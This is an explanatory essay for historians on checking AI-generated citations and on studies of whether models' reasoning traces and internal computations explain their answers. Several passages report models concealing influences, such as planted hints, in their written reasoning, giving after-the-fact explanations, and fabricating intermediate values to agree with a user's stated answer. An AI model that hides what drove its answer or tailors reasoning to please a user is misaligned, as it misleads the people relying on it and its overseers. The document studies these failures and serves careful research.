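Invented citations are easiest to explain in a model without web search. Footnotes follow such regular patterns that the model assigns high probabilities to a specialist's surname, a likely title, a suitable journal and a recent year, even if no such article exists. Training can also reward guessing, as ordinary accuracy scores do.

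In the best-known case, lawyers suing the airline Avianca in a US court filed a brief in 2023 that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. A judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the reply was yes. He needed to look for the case in a law library, because asking the same model to confirm a citation produces more generated text.

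*Generative AI and History in 2025*, an essay by a historian, argues that dismissing model output as plausible but riddled with mistakes might have been fair in 2023 or 2024 but is no longer accurate. Web search has made it easier for a model to avoid making things up, since it can cite pages it has just retrieved, but it can still misattribute a claim. The model may have read only a summary, attached the claim to the wrong page out of six, or dropped the word "perhaps".

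Reboul's thesis, for example, mentions Chabot's diary in a footnote, for a purpose unrelated to the fur trade. If a model cited the thesis as evidence that Chabot sketched Fort St. Joseph, the author, title and year would all be correct and the link would work. A hurried reader would accept the citation, although only the diary supports the claim.

Citations need checking even when the error rate is low. If each citation has a 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, an article with 60 citations has only a 30% chance of containing no mistakes. Obscure sources need the most attention because the model's training data contains less about them and readers are less likely to notice an error. New findings also come from these sources. Humphries reasonably but wrongly suspected that Chabot was an invention, and he could only find out by looking for the diary.

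### A checking sequence

The following questions are in order of how much work they usually take. A claim that fails one of them doesn't need the next.

1. Does the source exist? Look for it in a library catalogue or an archive's finding aid, without using the model's link. For the sketchbook, this means finding Reboul's thesis and Cleveland State's record of the microfilm. If the source isn't there, try a variant spelling before calling it invented, because models also garble real references.
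2. Does it say this? Read the passage and enough of the surrounding text to know who is speaking. Write down the exact words that support the claim. For the fort, those are Chabot's entry of 18 June and his description of the view. If the source is in a language the historian can't read, someone who can should check the translation.
3. Is it independent? Find out where the author got the information. Frobisher's note and Chabot's diary are separate records of the same journey, but a modern article that cites the diary adds nothing to it. The model's summary isn't a source at all.
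4. What would contradict it? Decide this before looking. An entry that put Chabot in Montreal on 8 June would rule him out as the artist of the Chaudière drawing, unless one of the dates was wrong. Paper made after 1808 would suggest a later copy. A companion who also sketched would be a rival candidate.

The last question takes the most effort because the historian has to look for evidence that nobody has offered her. She can open a new conversation with a model and ask for the best case that Chabot was not the artist, or for a list of everyone else known to have travelled the route that June. It doesn't matter much if the model is unreliable, because she will apply the same questions to whatever it finds. If it finds nothing, she has only weak evidence that Chabot was the artist, because she doesn't know how thoroughly it searched or which sources it could read.

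Sometimes she can't get past the second question, for example because the only copy is in a private collection. Qubit reports that Chabot wrote two travel accounts, one of which is in private hands in France. A historian could cite Reboul for that account's existence, but shouldn't attribute anything to it until she or someone she trusts has read it.

### When a second model agrees

Humphries later gave the same task to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. After about 35 minutes, it also named Chabot but didn't find the diary.

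The models' agreement would strongly support their answer if they had reasoned from separate evidence. Suppose two models each identify the right artist 70% of the time, their errors are independent, and a wrong answer is equally likely to be any of 20 other names. They will both be right in 49% of cases and both wrong in 9%, but they will give the same wrong name in only 0.45%, so an answer they agree on will be right 99% of the time.

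Now suppose that both models read the same misleading web page. They are both right in 60% of cases and both wrong, giving the same name, in 20%. In the remaining 20%, only one is right. Each model is still right 70% of the time, but when they agree, they are right in only 60 cases out of 80, or 75%, which is little better than one model alone.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
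| Accuracy of each model | 70% | 70% |
| Both right | 49% | 60% |
| Both give the same wrong name | 0.45% | 20% |
| Accuracy when they agree | 99% | 75% |

Different models are likely to share many errors, because developers train them on much of the same text and they search the same web. A mistaken attribution in an old reference book can reach them all through websites that copied it. Historians have long accounted for shared sources when comparing manuscripts. If five chronicles copy a lost sixth, historians count them as one witness to what it said.

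According to Centrum.cz, the second test in the sketchbook case took place after Humphries published his findings on 24 November. If so, a model with web search could have read the answer. But Fable's answer leaves out the diary, which nearly everything written about the discovery mentions, so Fable probably found Chabot through the other records. That suggests the name wasn't a fluke of one model's search, although another traveller who fitted those records equally well might have misled both models.

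A historian who wants a stronger check from a second model should give it different evidence. She could show one model only the drawings and captions, and another only the diary with the names removed, and ask each to reconstruct the traveller's dates and stops. Matching itineraries would be stronger evidence than two models naming Chabot from the same online records, and she could check both itineraries against the pages.

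## Testing whether the written reasoning explains the answer

Humphries didn't need to believe the model's account of how it found Chabot, because he had the diary. Without such a document, a historian has only the model's answer and its reasoning trace.

Suppose a researcher asks a model who wrote an anonymous pamphlet of 1722 about the wool trade. In its trace, the model lists the writer's enthusiasm for new schemes and his habit of arguing with imaginary opponents, notes that Daniel Defoe shared both, rules out two rivals and concludes that Defoe wrote it. A scholarly article might make the same argument. But scholars have credited Defoe with hundreds of anonymous pamphlets, so the texts used to train the model probably often give his name in answer to this sort of question. The model may have picked Defoe for that reason and then written an argument to support the choice.

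A trace is faithful to the degree that it reports what determined the answer. Ordinary training does little to make traces faithful. A model learns from texts in which people argue for conclusions, so it can produce an argument for almost any conclusion, and reinforcement learning usually rewards a correct answer whatever the trace contains. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Pavel Izmailov, who was on Anthropic's original reasoning-model team, says the chances that this training encourages faithful traces are "not very high".

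Many researchers treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation of its answer anyway. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 papers that built chains of thought into a model or dataset also regarded them as a way to interpret the model.

### Three questions about a trace

Separate tests are needed for whether the written argument is good, whether it caused the answer, and whether it leaves out something that influenced the answer. People often treat these as the same question.

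The historian can judge the argument about Defoe as she would a colleague's, by checking whether the pamphlet has these habits and whether other writers of the 1720s had them too. Scholars don't always report how they arrived at an idea either, and that doesn't matter if the argument holds. The other two questions become important when she wants to run the model on 300 more pamphlets without checking each argument, because a model that names Defoe by default will keep doing so.

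The quality of a model's written argument doesn't show whether that argument led to the answer. A model asked who wrote a pamphlet may recognise the text from an edition that names Defoe, then write a sound paragraph about style that had no effect on its answer. Or it may put a tax in the wrong year and rule out the real author for that reason. In that case the bad argument did affect the answer, and correcting the year would change it.

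A trace can also cause the answer and still omit an influence on it. Suppose a note in the file suggests that Defoe wrote the text. The note prompts the model to look for Defoe's writing habits, and the model names him as the author because of the habits it finds, but the trace never mentions the note.

### Planting a false footnote

To test for omissions, a researcher can add an influence herself and check whether the trace mentions it. In an invented example, the historian uses a model to attribute 200 anonymous pamphlets. She then runs them again, each with a false footnote in which a made-up scholar attributes the pamphlet to a plausible author other than the model's first answer. The model switches to the footnote's author for 60 pamphlets, and 24 of those 60 traces mention the footnote. The disclosure rate is therefore 40%, with a 95% interval of about 29% to 53%.

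The other 140 pamphlets don't count towards this rate because the footnote had no visible influence for the model to disclose, though the model may mention it in some of their traces.

She also needs control runs without the footnote, because some answers change from run to run anyway. Suppose she repeats the original prompt and 12 of the 200 answers change to the author named in the footnote. The footnote then probably caused only about 48 of the 60 switches, and she can't tell which 48. The disclosure rate could therefore be as low as 25% (12 of 48), if the model mentioned the footnote in all 12 chance switches, or as high as 50% (24 of 48), if it mentioned the footnote in none of them.

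Repeated runs would narrow this range. If the model names the author suggested by the footnote in 1 run out of 20 without the footnote and 15 out of 20 with it, the footnote explains nearly all of those 15 answers. She should also try a footnote that cites the same scholar but suggests no author, in case adding any footnote changes the answers. The suggested names should be wrong, because a model that switches to the right author may have read the pamphlet better the second time.

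### Results of hint tests

Turpin and colleagues (2023) made this kind of test well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, before reasoning models existed. They biased the prompts for difficult reasoning tasks, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority or arranging the worked examples so that the correct answers followed a pattern. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that these cues systematically changed the models' answers without appearing in their explanations.

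*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) applied the test to reasoning models, using six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not a sign that the reasoning includes everything that influenced the answer. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints more often, its reasoning mentioned this in fewer than 2% of cases.

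Young then ran a larger version on 12 open-weight reasoning models, some of them released in early 2026. He used 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint, each pointing to a wrong answer. Overall, when the models switched to the hinted answer, they disclosed the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. The rate also varied greatly with the kind of hint.

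| Hint | Answers that switched to it | Share disclosed in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

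A scholarly footnote most resembles the professor's opinion, which the models left out of nearly half the relevant traces.

Young's controls were weak because each model answered each question without a hint only once, so the study doesn't measure how many answers would have changed anyway. The sixth hint gives a rough idea. It added no text and only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, but 186 answers still switched to it. If 186 of the 650 switches in the first row were due to chance, and none of those traces counted as a disclosure, the disclosure rate for the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

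### What counts as disclosure

DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 39% of hints in Anthropic's test and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a different scoring method.

The scoring method alone can make a large difference to the measured rate of disclosure. Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 traces in three ways in a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*. A keyword search found disclosure in 74.4% of them. Sending the traces without a keyword to three judge models raised the figure to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer, put it at 69.7%. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the keyword search with judges found disclosure in 97.3% of traces, and Sonnet found it in 53.9%. The ranking of models changed too, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one method and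 seventh by another.

Most of the disagreement is about traces that mention the hint but not the model's reliance on it. In the pamphlet test, a model might write that the footnote suggests Defoe but that style should decide, and then conclude that the style is Defoe's. A keyword search counts this as disclosure, but a strict judge doesn't. If nine of the historian's 24 traces are like this, her disclosure rate is 40% by keyword search and 25% by the strict judge's count.

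She should report both figures and read all 60 traces herself, ideally with a colleague who labels them separately. Young compared his scoring methods with one another but not with human labels, so his results can't show which method is right.

### Cutting and altering the trace

To find out whether the written argument affected the answer, which a hint test doesn't show, researchers change the trace and see whether the answer changes. If the model already names Defoe when they stop it after one sentence, the remaining 30 sentences probably didn't determine the answer.

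Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tried several such changes on an early Anthropic model. In one question, 30% of an imaginary people own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model continued from the error and got 6%. That wasn't among the options, so it chose 4.67%, which shows that the written steps affected its answer.

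The trace changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. The model scored 96% on the easiest science questions with or without a trace, while on algebra the trace raised its score from 28% to 43%. On a test of logical reasoning, however, the trace changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point. A researcher therefore can't tell from how much the trace improves accuracy whether the answers depend on it.

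The team also replaced traces with rows of dots to test whether the model was benefiting only from the extra computation that more tokens allow. Accuracy didn't improve, so the words mattered. That may not hold for every model, since Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 paper in which dots worked in place of a readable trace.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured the effect of individual steps. They altered the numbers in a step slightly and recorded how far the probability of the model's original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too, then averaged the two effects:

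score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose that altering a step lowers the probability from 0.97 to 0.95 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.60 to 0.20 when they are not. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.02 + 0.40) / 2, or 0.21. The step serves as a backup for the others, so it would seem useless if tested only on the intact trace.

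Zhao and colleagues called a step decorative if it scored 0.005 or less. On a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of steps were decorative for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, whereas removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. In some decorative steps, the model appeared to check its own work. In one example, the researchers altered the earlier numbers, and the model wrote down the wrong answer despite a correct check immediately before it. So when a model tells a historian that it will double-check a date, the check may have little effect on its answer.

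The percentages probably don't apply to her pamphlets. Most of the problems were mathematical, and the method works by altering numbers, but an argument about prose style contains few numbers. The result also depends on how easy the problems are, because if a model already assigns a high probability to its answer before it starts writing, no step can have much effect.

A small effect doesn't prove that a trace is false either. If the style leads the model to Defoe before it writes a word, and the trace then describes that style accurately, deleting the description won't change the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared two models, one of them more faithful by an outside criterion, and found that removing the trace shifted the more faithful model's answers less. A researcher who assumed that a bigger shift means a more faithful trace would have ranked the two models in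 the wrong order.

### How well people read traces

Most scholars will read the trace without running any of these tests. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested how well readers can tell which sentences in it influenced which others.

Researchers took reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 had written for 15 grade-school maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it was counted as depending on the deleted one. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions, each of which asked them to pick which of four sentences a later sentence depended on. They were right 29% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, and nobody scored above 48%. Neither knowledge of AI nor taking longer helped.

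Participants weren't much more accurate when they agreed. On 25 of the questions, at least half of them chose the same sentence, and that choice was right 40% of the time (the abstract gives 42%). With only 25 questions, the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 59%, so this result is compatible with guessing.

The study may have tested something other than what people look for in an argument. In one problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Participants had to choose the earlier sentence that explained "Each sprint is 60 meters", and most people would look for the one that contains the figure. The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", because without it the model wrote about what to do next instead of restating the distance. That effect has little to do with why the answer is 540 metres. The study shows that readers can't predict how a trace would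 change if a sentence were cut, but not that they would misjudge whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

### The case for using traces

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful, since any short account of a large computation has to leave things out. They took traces from small models that had followed a hint without mentioning it, and replaced each trace with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one it changed 60%. When an answer changed, the trace had helped to produce the original answer even though it left out the hint.

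Their evidence that traces omit the hint only for lack of space is weaker. They sampled many traces per question and counted a success if at least one mentioned the hint. With 16 traces, one model's success rate was close to 90% for a hint attributed to a professor. But a model that mentions the hint in just 13% of its traces would reach about the same rate, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is 89%, and someone who reads only one of its traces will usually find no mention. Extra traces hardly raised the success rate for hints in metadata or in marks beside the answers.

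Still, the distinction is useful to a historian. An incomplete trace can contain true and relevant claims that she can check, whereas a bare answer of "Defoe" gives her nothing to look up. If the model writes that the pamphlet refers to a law of 1721, she can look up the law and find the reference in the pamphlet. If the law dates from 1721 and the pamphlet does refer to it, the pamphlet can't be earlier than that, regardless of why the model made the claim.

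METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, defends traces on different grounds in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It recommends treating a trace less as a narrative than as a scratchpad where the model keeps track of work that needs planning or memory. On this view, a trace should be most informative when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning.

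Results on 2026 models give this some support. In a replication on 11 models, including GPT-5.5, Dhoot compared plain hints with hints that the model had to work out. For example, the prompt might number the letters from A = 0 and say that the correct option is (X + D) mod 4, which is (23 + 3) mod 4 = 2, or C. All the models followed plain hints more often than chance, frequently without saying so. They followed the harder hints at close to the chance rate, and when they did follow one, they generally did the arithmetic in the trace.

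How much writing a task requires depends on the model, though. Some newer models in Dhoot's tests could multiply large numbers without writing anything down, but most of the others couldn't. As models improve, fewer tasks may require them to write out their reasoning.

A footnote that names Defoe is a simple hint that the model can follow without any calculation, so attributing a text may be easy to do without written reasoning. The model is more likely to need written steps to reconstruct a traveller's route from 40 letters that date events by saints' days, and the historian can check each conversion from saint's day to calendar date.

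### When the provider shows only a summary

Many historians will never see the full trace. OpenAI has withheld the raw traces of its reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy, according to Quanta Magazine. After an OpenAI model solved a well-known geometry problem in May 2026, the company released a "rewritten summary" that two human experts had produced with the help of another OpenAI model. An OpenAI researcher told the magazine that the company had released the chain of thought.

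If a summary doesn't mention the false footnote, the model may have left it out of its trace, or the summarizer may have dropped it. The final answer can't substitute for the trace. In Young's *Lie to Me*, a keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and none of its answers. Without the trace, the historian also can't run tests that cut or alter it.

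She can alter the evidence instead. Suppose the summary gives Scottish spellings as the main reason for attributing a pamphlet to a writer from Edinburgh. She modernises the spellings, changes nothing else and runs each version 20 times. If the model names the Edinburgh writer in 17 runs with the old spellings and five with the new, the spellings matter. If the counts are 17 and 16, the model can reach its answer without them, either because other evidence is enough or because the stated reason had nothing to do with the answer. Removing the other evidence cited in the summary, one piece at a time and then all together, would help to distinguish these two explanations.

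The historian can also ask the same question in reverse. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful traces on ordinary benchmark questions, without planting hints. One warning sign is that a model gives the same answer to a question and its reverse, with a different argument each time. She could ask whether one pamphlet is earlier than another and then, in a new conversation, whether it is later. If the model says yes both times, at least one of its arguments is wrong, and a tendency to say yes may explain both answers better than its arguments do.

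## Explaining an answer from the model's internal computation

A historian might find that a model stops attributing a pamphlet to an Edinburgh writer when she modernises the spellings. This shows that the spellings affect the answer, but not how. The model might treat them as evidence of a Scottish author, or they might help it recognise a printed edition that names the writer. With an open model, researchers can look for evidence of either process in its internal computation.

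### Layers and activations

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Meta's Llama-2-7B uses 4,096 numbers per token and 32 layers. Each layer calculates an update and adds it to the list. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. Another part, the MLP, consists of units called neurons and processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to calculate a score, or logit, for every possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities. The numbers the model calculates along the way are called activations.

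Suppose a model that writes years one digit at a time is completing the sentence "Leviathan's author died in the year 1". The next digit should be 6, because Thomas Hobbes died in 1679. The model may identify Hobbes and then retrieve his date of death, or it may only associate the title with the seventeenth century. Both routes give 6, but a model that makes only that association will get Hobbes's birth year wrong, because he was born in 1588.

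### Reading information with probes

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a property from activations. To build one for death years, they run thousands of names through the language model, save the activations at one layer and fit a formula such as

predicted year = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

where the a's are activations and the probe learns b and the w's. With only two activations, 2 and −1, weights of 150 and 50, and b = 1,400, the prediction is 1,400 + 300 − 50 = 1650. The researchers then test the formula on names they left out of the training.

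In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained probes on the internal activations of Llama-2 models to predict the death years of 37,539 historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. The probes explained 79% of the variance with the smallest model and 84% with the largest. Other probes recovered the latitude and longitude of places. These models are old and don't write reasoning traces, but the study is still worth knowing because later researchers have tested its claims.

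The main weakness of a probe is that it can detect information the model doesn't use. An archivist can date a letter from its watermark even if the writer never looked at the watermark. Similarly, a probe might detect a pamphlet's date inside a model that would attribute the pamphlet to Defoe whatever its date. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information detected.

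To show that a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change the information and see whether the answer changes. Gurnee and Tegmark tried this with one neuron in Llama-2-7B that tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. They set the neuron to different values while the model completed sentences ending "was written in 19", and the predicted decade changed for all three works in their example. This is decent evidence that the model uses that neuron for that kind of sentence, but it doesn't show that the model uses whatever their probe for death years detects.

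A probe can also learn something other than the intended property. Suppose a historian has 2,000 letters by 50 people, each of whom wrote in only one of five decades. She trains a probe on half of each person's letters, and it gives the right decade for 90% of the rest. The probe may have learned to recognise each writer and memorised that writer's decade.

She can check for this with a control task, in which she assigns each writer a decade at random and trains a new probe on the false decades. If the new probe gets 85% right on the remaining letters, the original 90% is weak evidence about dates, because a probe of this kind can evidently memorise a decade for each writer. If it gets about 20%, which is chance, memorisation can't explain the 90%. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed such controls in 2019. They make it clearer what a probe has learned, but they don't show that the model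 uses that information.

Another useful control measures how much can be predicted from the words alone, before the model processes them. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, replaced Llama-2's activations with static word vectors, which are lists of numbers based on which words tend to occur near each other. A name has the same vector wherever it appears. These vectors explained 42% to 57% of the variance in death years, compared with 78% for Llama-2-7B's activations.

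Much of the remaining advantage seems to come from identifying which person a name refers to. When Barenholtz used a separate static vector for each person with a Wikipedia article, the vectors explained 80%, compared with 82% for Llama-2-7B on the same people. The comparison favours the vectors somewhat, because Barenholtz had already matched each one to the right person.

The probes were also much less precise than the percentages suggest. The probe for Llama-2-7B had a median error of 95 years and was poor at ordering people who died in the same century. John Locke died in 1704, 25 years after Hobbes, so the probe would be little help in telling them apart, though the model itself may be able to give both dates exactly.

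Gurnee and Tegmark had tried to rule out simple sorting by century. They left one century at a time out of the probe's training, and its errors hardly grew. When Barenholtz left out a fifth of the figures at a time, such as everyone who died before 1151, the variance explained fell from 78% to 19%. The tests used different measures, but the results are compatible, because a probe can place a missing century between its neighbours more easily than it can extrapolate to the whole early Middle Ages.

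Barenholtz argues that accurate probes can't establish that a language model has an internal timeline, but doesn't claim that language models lack one. The largest model in the study had only 7 billion parameters. A historian with her own probe can compare it with word vectors using little computation and no further access to the language model.

### Copying activations between prompts

Activation patching tests whether the activations at a particular place affect the answer. It takes three runs, called clean, corrupt and patched in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026). If the original prompt is about the death of Hobbes, the altered prompt could ask about the author of *Two Treatises of Government*, Locke, so that the correct next digit after "died in the year 1" is 7.

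The score in each run is the logit for 6 minus the logit for 7. These figures are invented.

| Run | Prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | *Leviathan* | 3.0 |
| Altered | *Two Treatises* | −1.0 |
| Patched | *Two Treatises*, with activations from the clean run copied in at one place | 2.2 |

In the clean run, the model prefers 6 by odds of about 20 to 1 (e³). In the altered run, it prefers 7 by about 2.7 to 1. The researcher then runs the altered prompt again, but replaces the activations at the last token of the title, in one middle layer, with those from the clean run. The later layers do their work as usual. The share of the original preference that returns is

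recovery = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered)

or (2.2 + 1.0) / (3.0 + 1.0) = 80%. The model again prefers 6, by about 9 to 1, although its prompt still names Locke's book.

This doesn't mean that 80% of the computation happens at that place. Copying activations somewhere else might also recover 80%, because information passes through many places on its way to the answer. Copying the whole list of activations at the final token after the last layer would recover 100% without showing where the computation happens, since the model calculates the logits from that list.

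The researcher should also copy the activations in the other direction, from the altered run into the clean one. If the score falls only from 3.0 to 2.5, the copy has removed an eighth of the difference between the two runs' scores. The activations at that place would then be nearly enough to produce the answer but not necessary for it, perhaps because other parts of the model can supply the same information.

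Recovery can be high even if the copied activations identify only Hobbes's century and not Hobbes himself. Because the model processes text from left to right, its activations at the title can't depend on whether the sentence later mentions death or birth. The researcher can therefore copy them into "The author of *Two Treatises of Government* was born in the year 1". Locke was born in 1632, so the usual answer is 6. The answer should change to 5 if the copied activations identify Hobbes, who was born in 1588, and stay at 6 if they encode only "seventeenth century".

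### Controls for patching

The main weakness of patching is that an intervention can change an answer just by disrupting the model. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) set 12 influential neurons to zero in a small model that was choosing between two capital cities. The model's preference for the right capital fell by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the influential neurons also had a similar effect on new questions.

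When Yavuz replaced these neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the model's answers barely changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so they can't have carried the information about which capital was right. The model needs these neurons to answer, even though they don't store knowledge about capitals.

In a harder test, Yavuz asked three small models questions that required an intermediate step, such as identifying Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* to reach the answer "Scar". When Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the main character, the models answered "Simba" instead. Across all questions, the models began with the intermediate answer in 26 of 32 cases. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons never changed which answer they preferred.

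Activations from an unrelated question also reduced the model's preference for the right answer, typically by 85% to 92%, though the estimates were imprecise. Part of the effect therefore came from disrupting the model. Yavuz worked alone on very small models, but the experiment shows why a comparison with random neurons isn't enough.

The researcher should copy activations from a third book into the sentence about Locke. Machiavelli died in 1527, so activations from *The Prince* should raise the logit for 5. If they raise the logit for 6 relative to 7 as much as those from *Leviathan* did, the patch is probably just suppressing the 7.

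If a reasoning model has already written "Hobbes" in its trace, a patch at the title may do nothing, because the model can read the name again in the trace. The researcher should let the model write a new trace after each patch. Since traces vary from run to run, she'll need to repeat both the patched and unpatched runs many times.

### Features and attribution graphs

Patching can show where something important happens but may not show what the activations mean. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, directions in the activations that each stand for one concept. A sparse autoencoder, a common tool for finding them, learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each list of activations as a combination of a few of them:

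activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction, and the corresponding z is its strength, which is usually zero. People or language models label a feature based on the texts on which it is strongest. A feature that is strong on discussions of Hobbes, *Leviathan* and the state of nature might get the label "Hobbes".

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this research, points out that features describe activations in isolation, but many behaviours depend on several components working together. An attribution graph is meant to show how these components interact. Its points are features, and its arrows estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. Anthropic, quoted in Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, describes these graphs as tracing the intermediate steps from one prompt to one response.

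*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a small commercial model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before it answered "Austin". The researchers then suppressed or added features to check whether the answer changed as the graph predicted. A graph for the sentence about *Leviathan* could similarly show whether features for Hobbes contribute to the 6, but without such a check, an arrow in a graph is only a hypothesis about cause and effect.

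### Known and unknown names

The most useful result for historians concerns invented facts. Lindsey and colleagues found features in Haiku that were active by default and made it more likely to decline to answer. Other features, which were active for familiar names, suppressed them. Haiku therefore answered when asked which sport Michael Jordan played, but declined when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name. When the researchers artificially activated the features for familiar names, Haiku answered that Batkin played chess.

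This suggests how a model comes to invent facts about real people. A name may be familiar enough that the model doesn't decline to answer, even when it lacks the information to answer correctly. When the researchers asked for a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he hadn't written. They thought the familiar name had probably suppressed the features for declining to answer.

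The vicomte de Chabot, whom GPT-6.2 Astra named as the artist of the Yale sketchbook, might cause the same problem for a model without web search, because his family is famous but he isn't.

The explanation comes from a small model older than most now sold, so a historian can't assume that it applies to the one she uses. She can test its predictions, even on a closed model, by switching off web search and asking for the birthplaces of 50 famous people, 50 obscure people and 50 invented people. If the model gives wrong birthplaces for one of the famous people, 15 of the obscure and three of the invented, the pattern fits the explanation. A difference as large as 15 against three would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

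She could use the result to see which answers need the most checking, though it wouldn't prove that the same features are responsible. Without the study of Haiku, she might not have thought to compare these groups.

### How the model added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. Their graph showed two calculations happening in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 to get 15 and carrying the 1.

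The model's explanation describes a correct way to add, but it doesn't match the calculation in the graph. The graph gives stronger evidence than a test on the text alone, which could show that the explanation left something out but not what the model did instead.

However, Haiku isn't a reasoning model, and it gave this explanation after it had answered. A model that writes "carry the 1" before answering may well use that step. The example is a good reason not to ask a model afterwards how it dated a charter, but a weak reason to dismiss every reasoning trace.

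Another of the team's examples is closer to a reasoning trace. They asked Haiku for five times the cosine of a large number and told it that the user had got 4. Haiku couldn't calculate the cosine, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8, so the product was 4. According to the graph, it had chosen 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer. A historian who tells a model that she dates a letter to 1640 may similarly get an argument with evidence chosen to support that date.

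### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens uses a model's activations to identify concepts the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it says them. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the lens measures the causal effect of activations on later outputs, averaged over many contexts.

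Gurnee and colleagues call the concepts this method finds the J-space. They report that a model can describe these concepts, hold them in mind on request, use them as silent intermediate steps and pass them to many other computations. They compare the J-space to the global workspace, a theory of how information becomes conscious in the brain. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) illustrates the comparison by contrasting a deliberate plan to go shopping, which people can describe, with posture, which their brains adjust without their noticing. *J-Space*, an independent explanation that reproduces a small example on an open model, stresses that the result neither shows nor rules out that Claude has experiences.

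The lens might help a historian who uses a model to attribute pamphlets. If it shows that the model is ready to output "Defoe" before the trace has discussed the author's style, she has reason to suspect that the argument about style came after the conclusion. She should still patch or suppress the activations involved to test whether they affect the answer, because Defoe might have been only one of several candidates at that point.

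She should be more careful when interpreting what the lens doesn't show. If the false footnote she planted doesn't appear, it may still have affected the answer through processing outside the J-space. The lens also relies on averages over many contexts, so it could misread an unusual one.

### Features in untrained networks

Researchers often trust a feature because its label predicts where it will be active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this evidence by running sparse autoencoders on trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, especially with larger models, the labels predicted feature activity about as well for the random copies as for the trained models.

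Even an untrained network produces similar activations each time the word "king" appears, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "king". Someone can label that feature correctly, but the label describes the text rather than anything the network learned.

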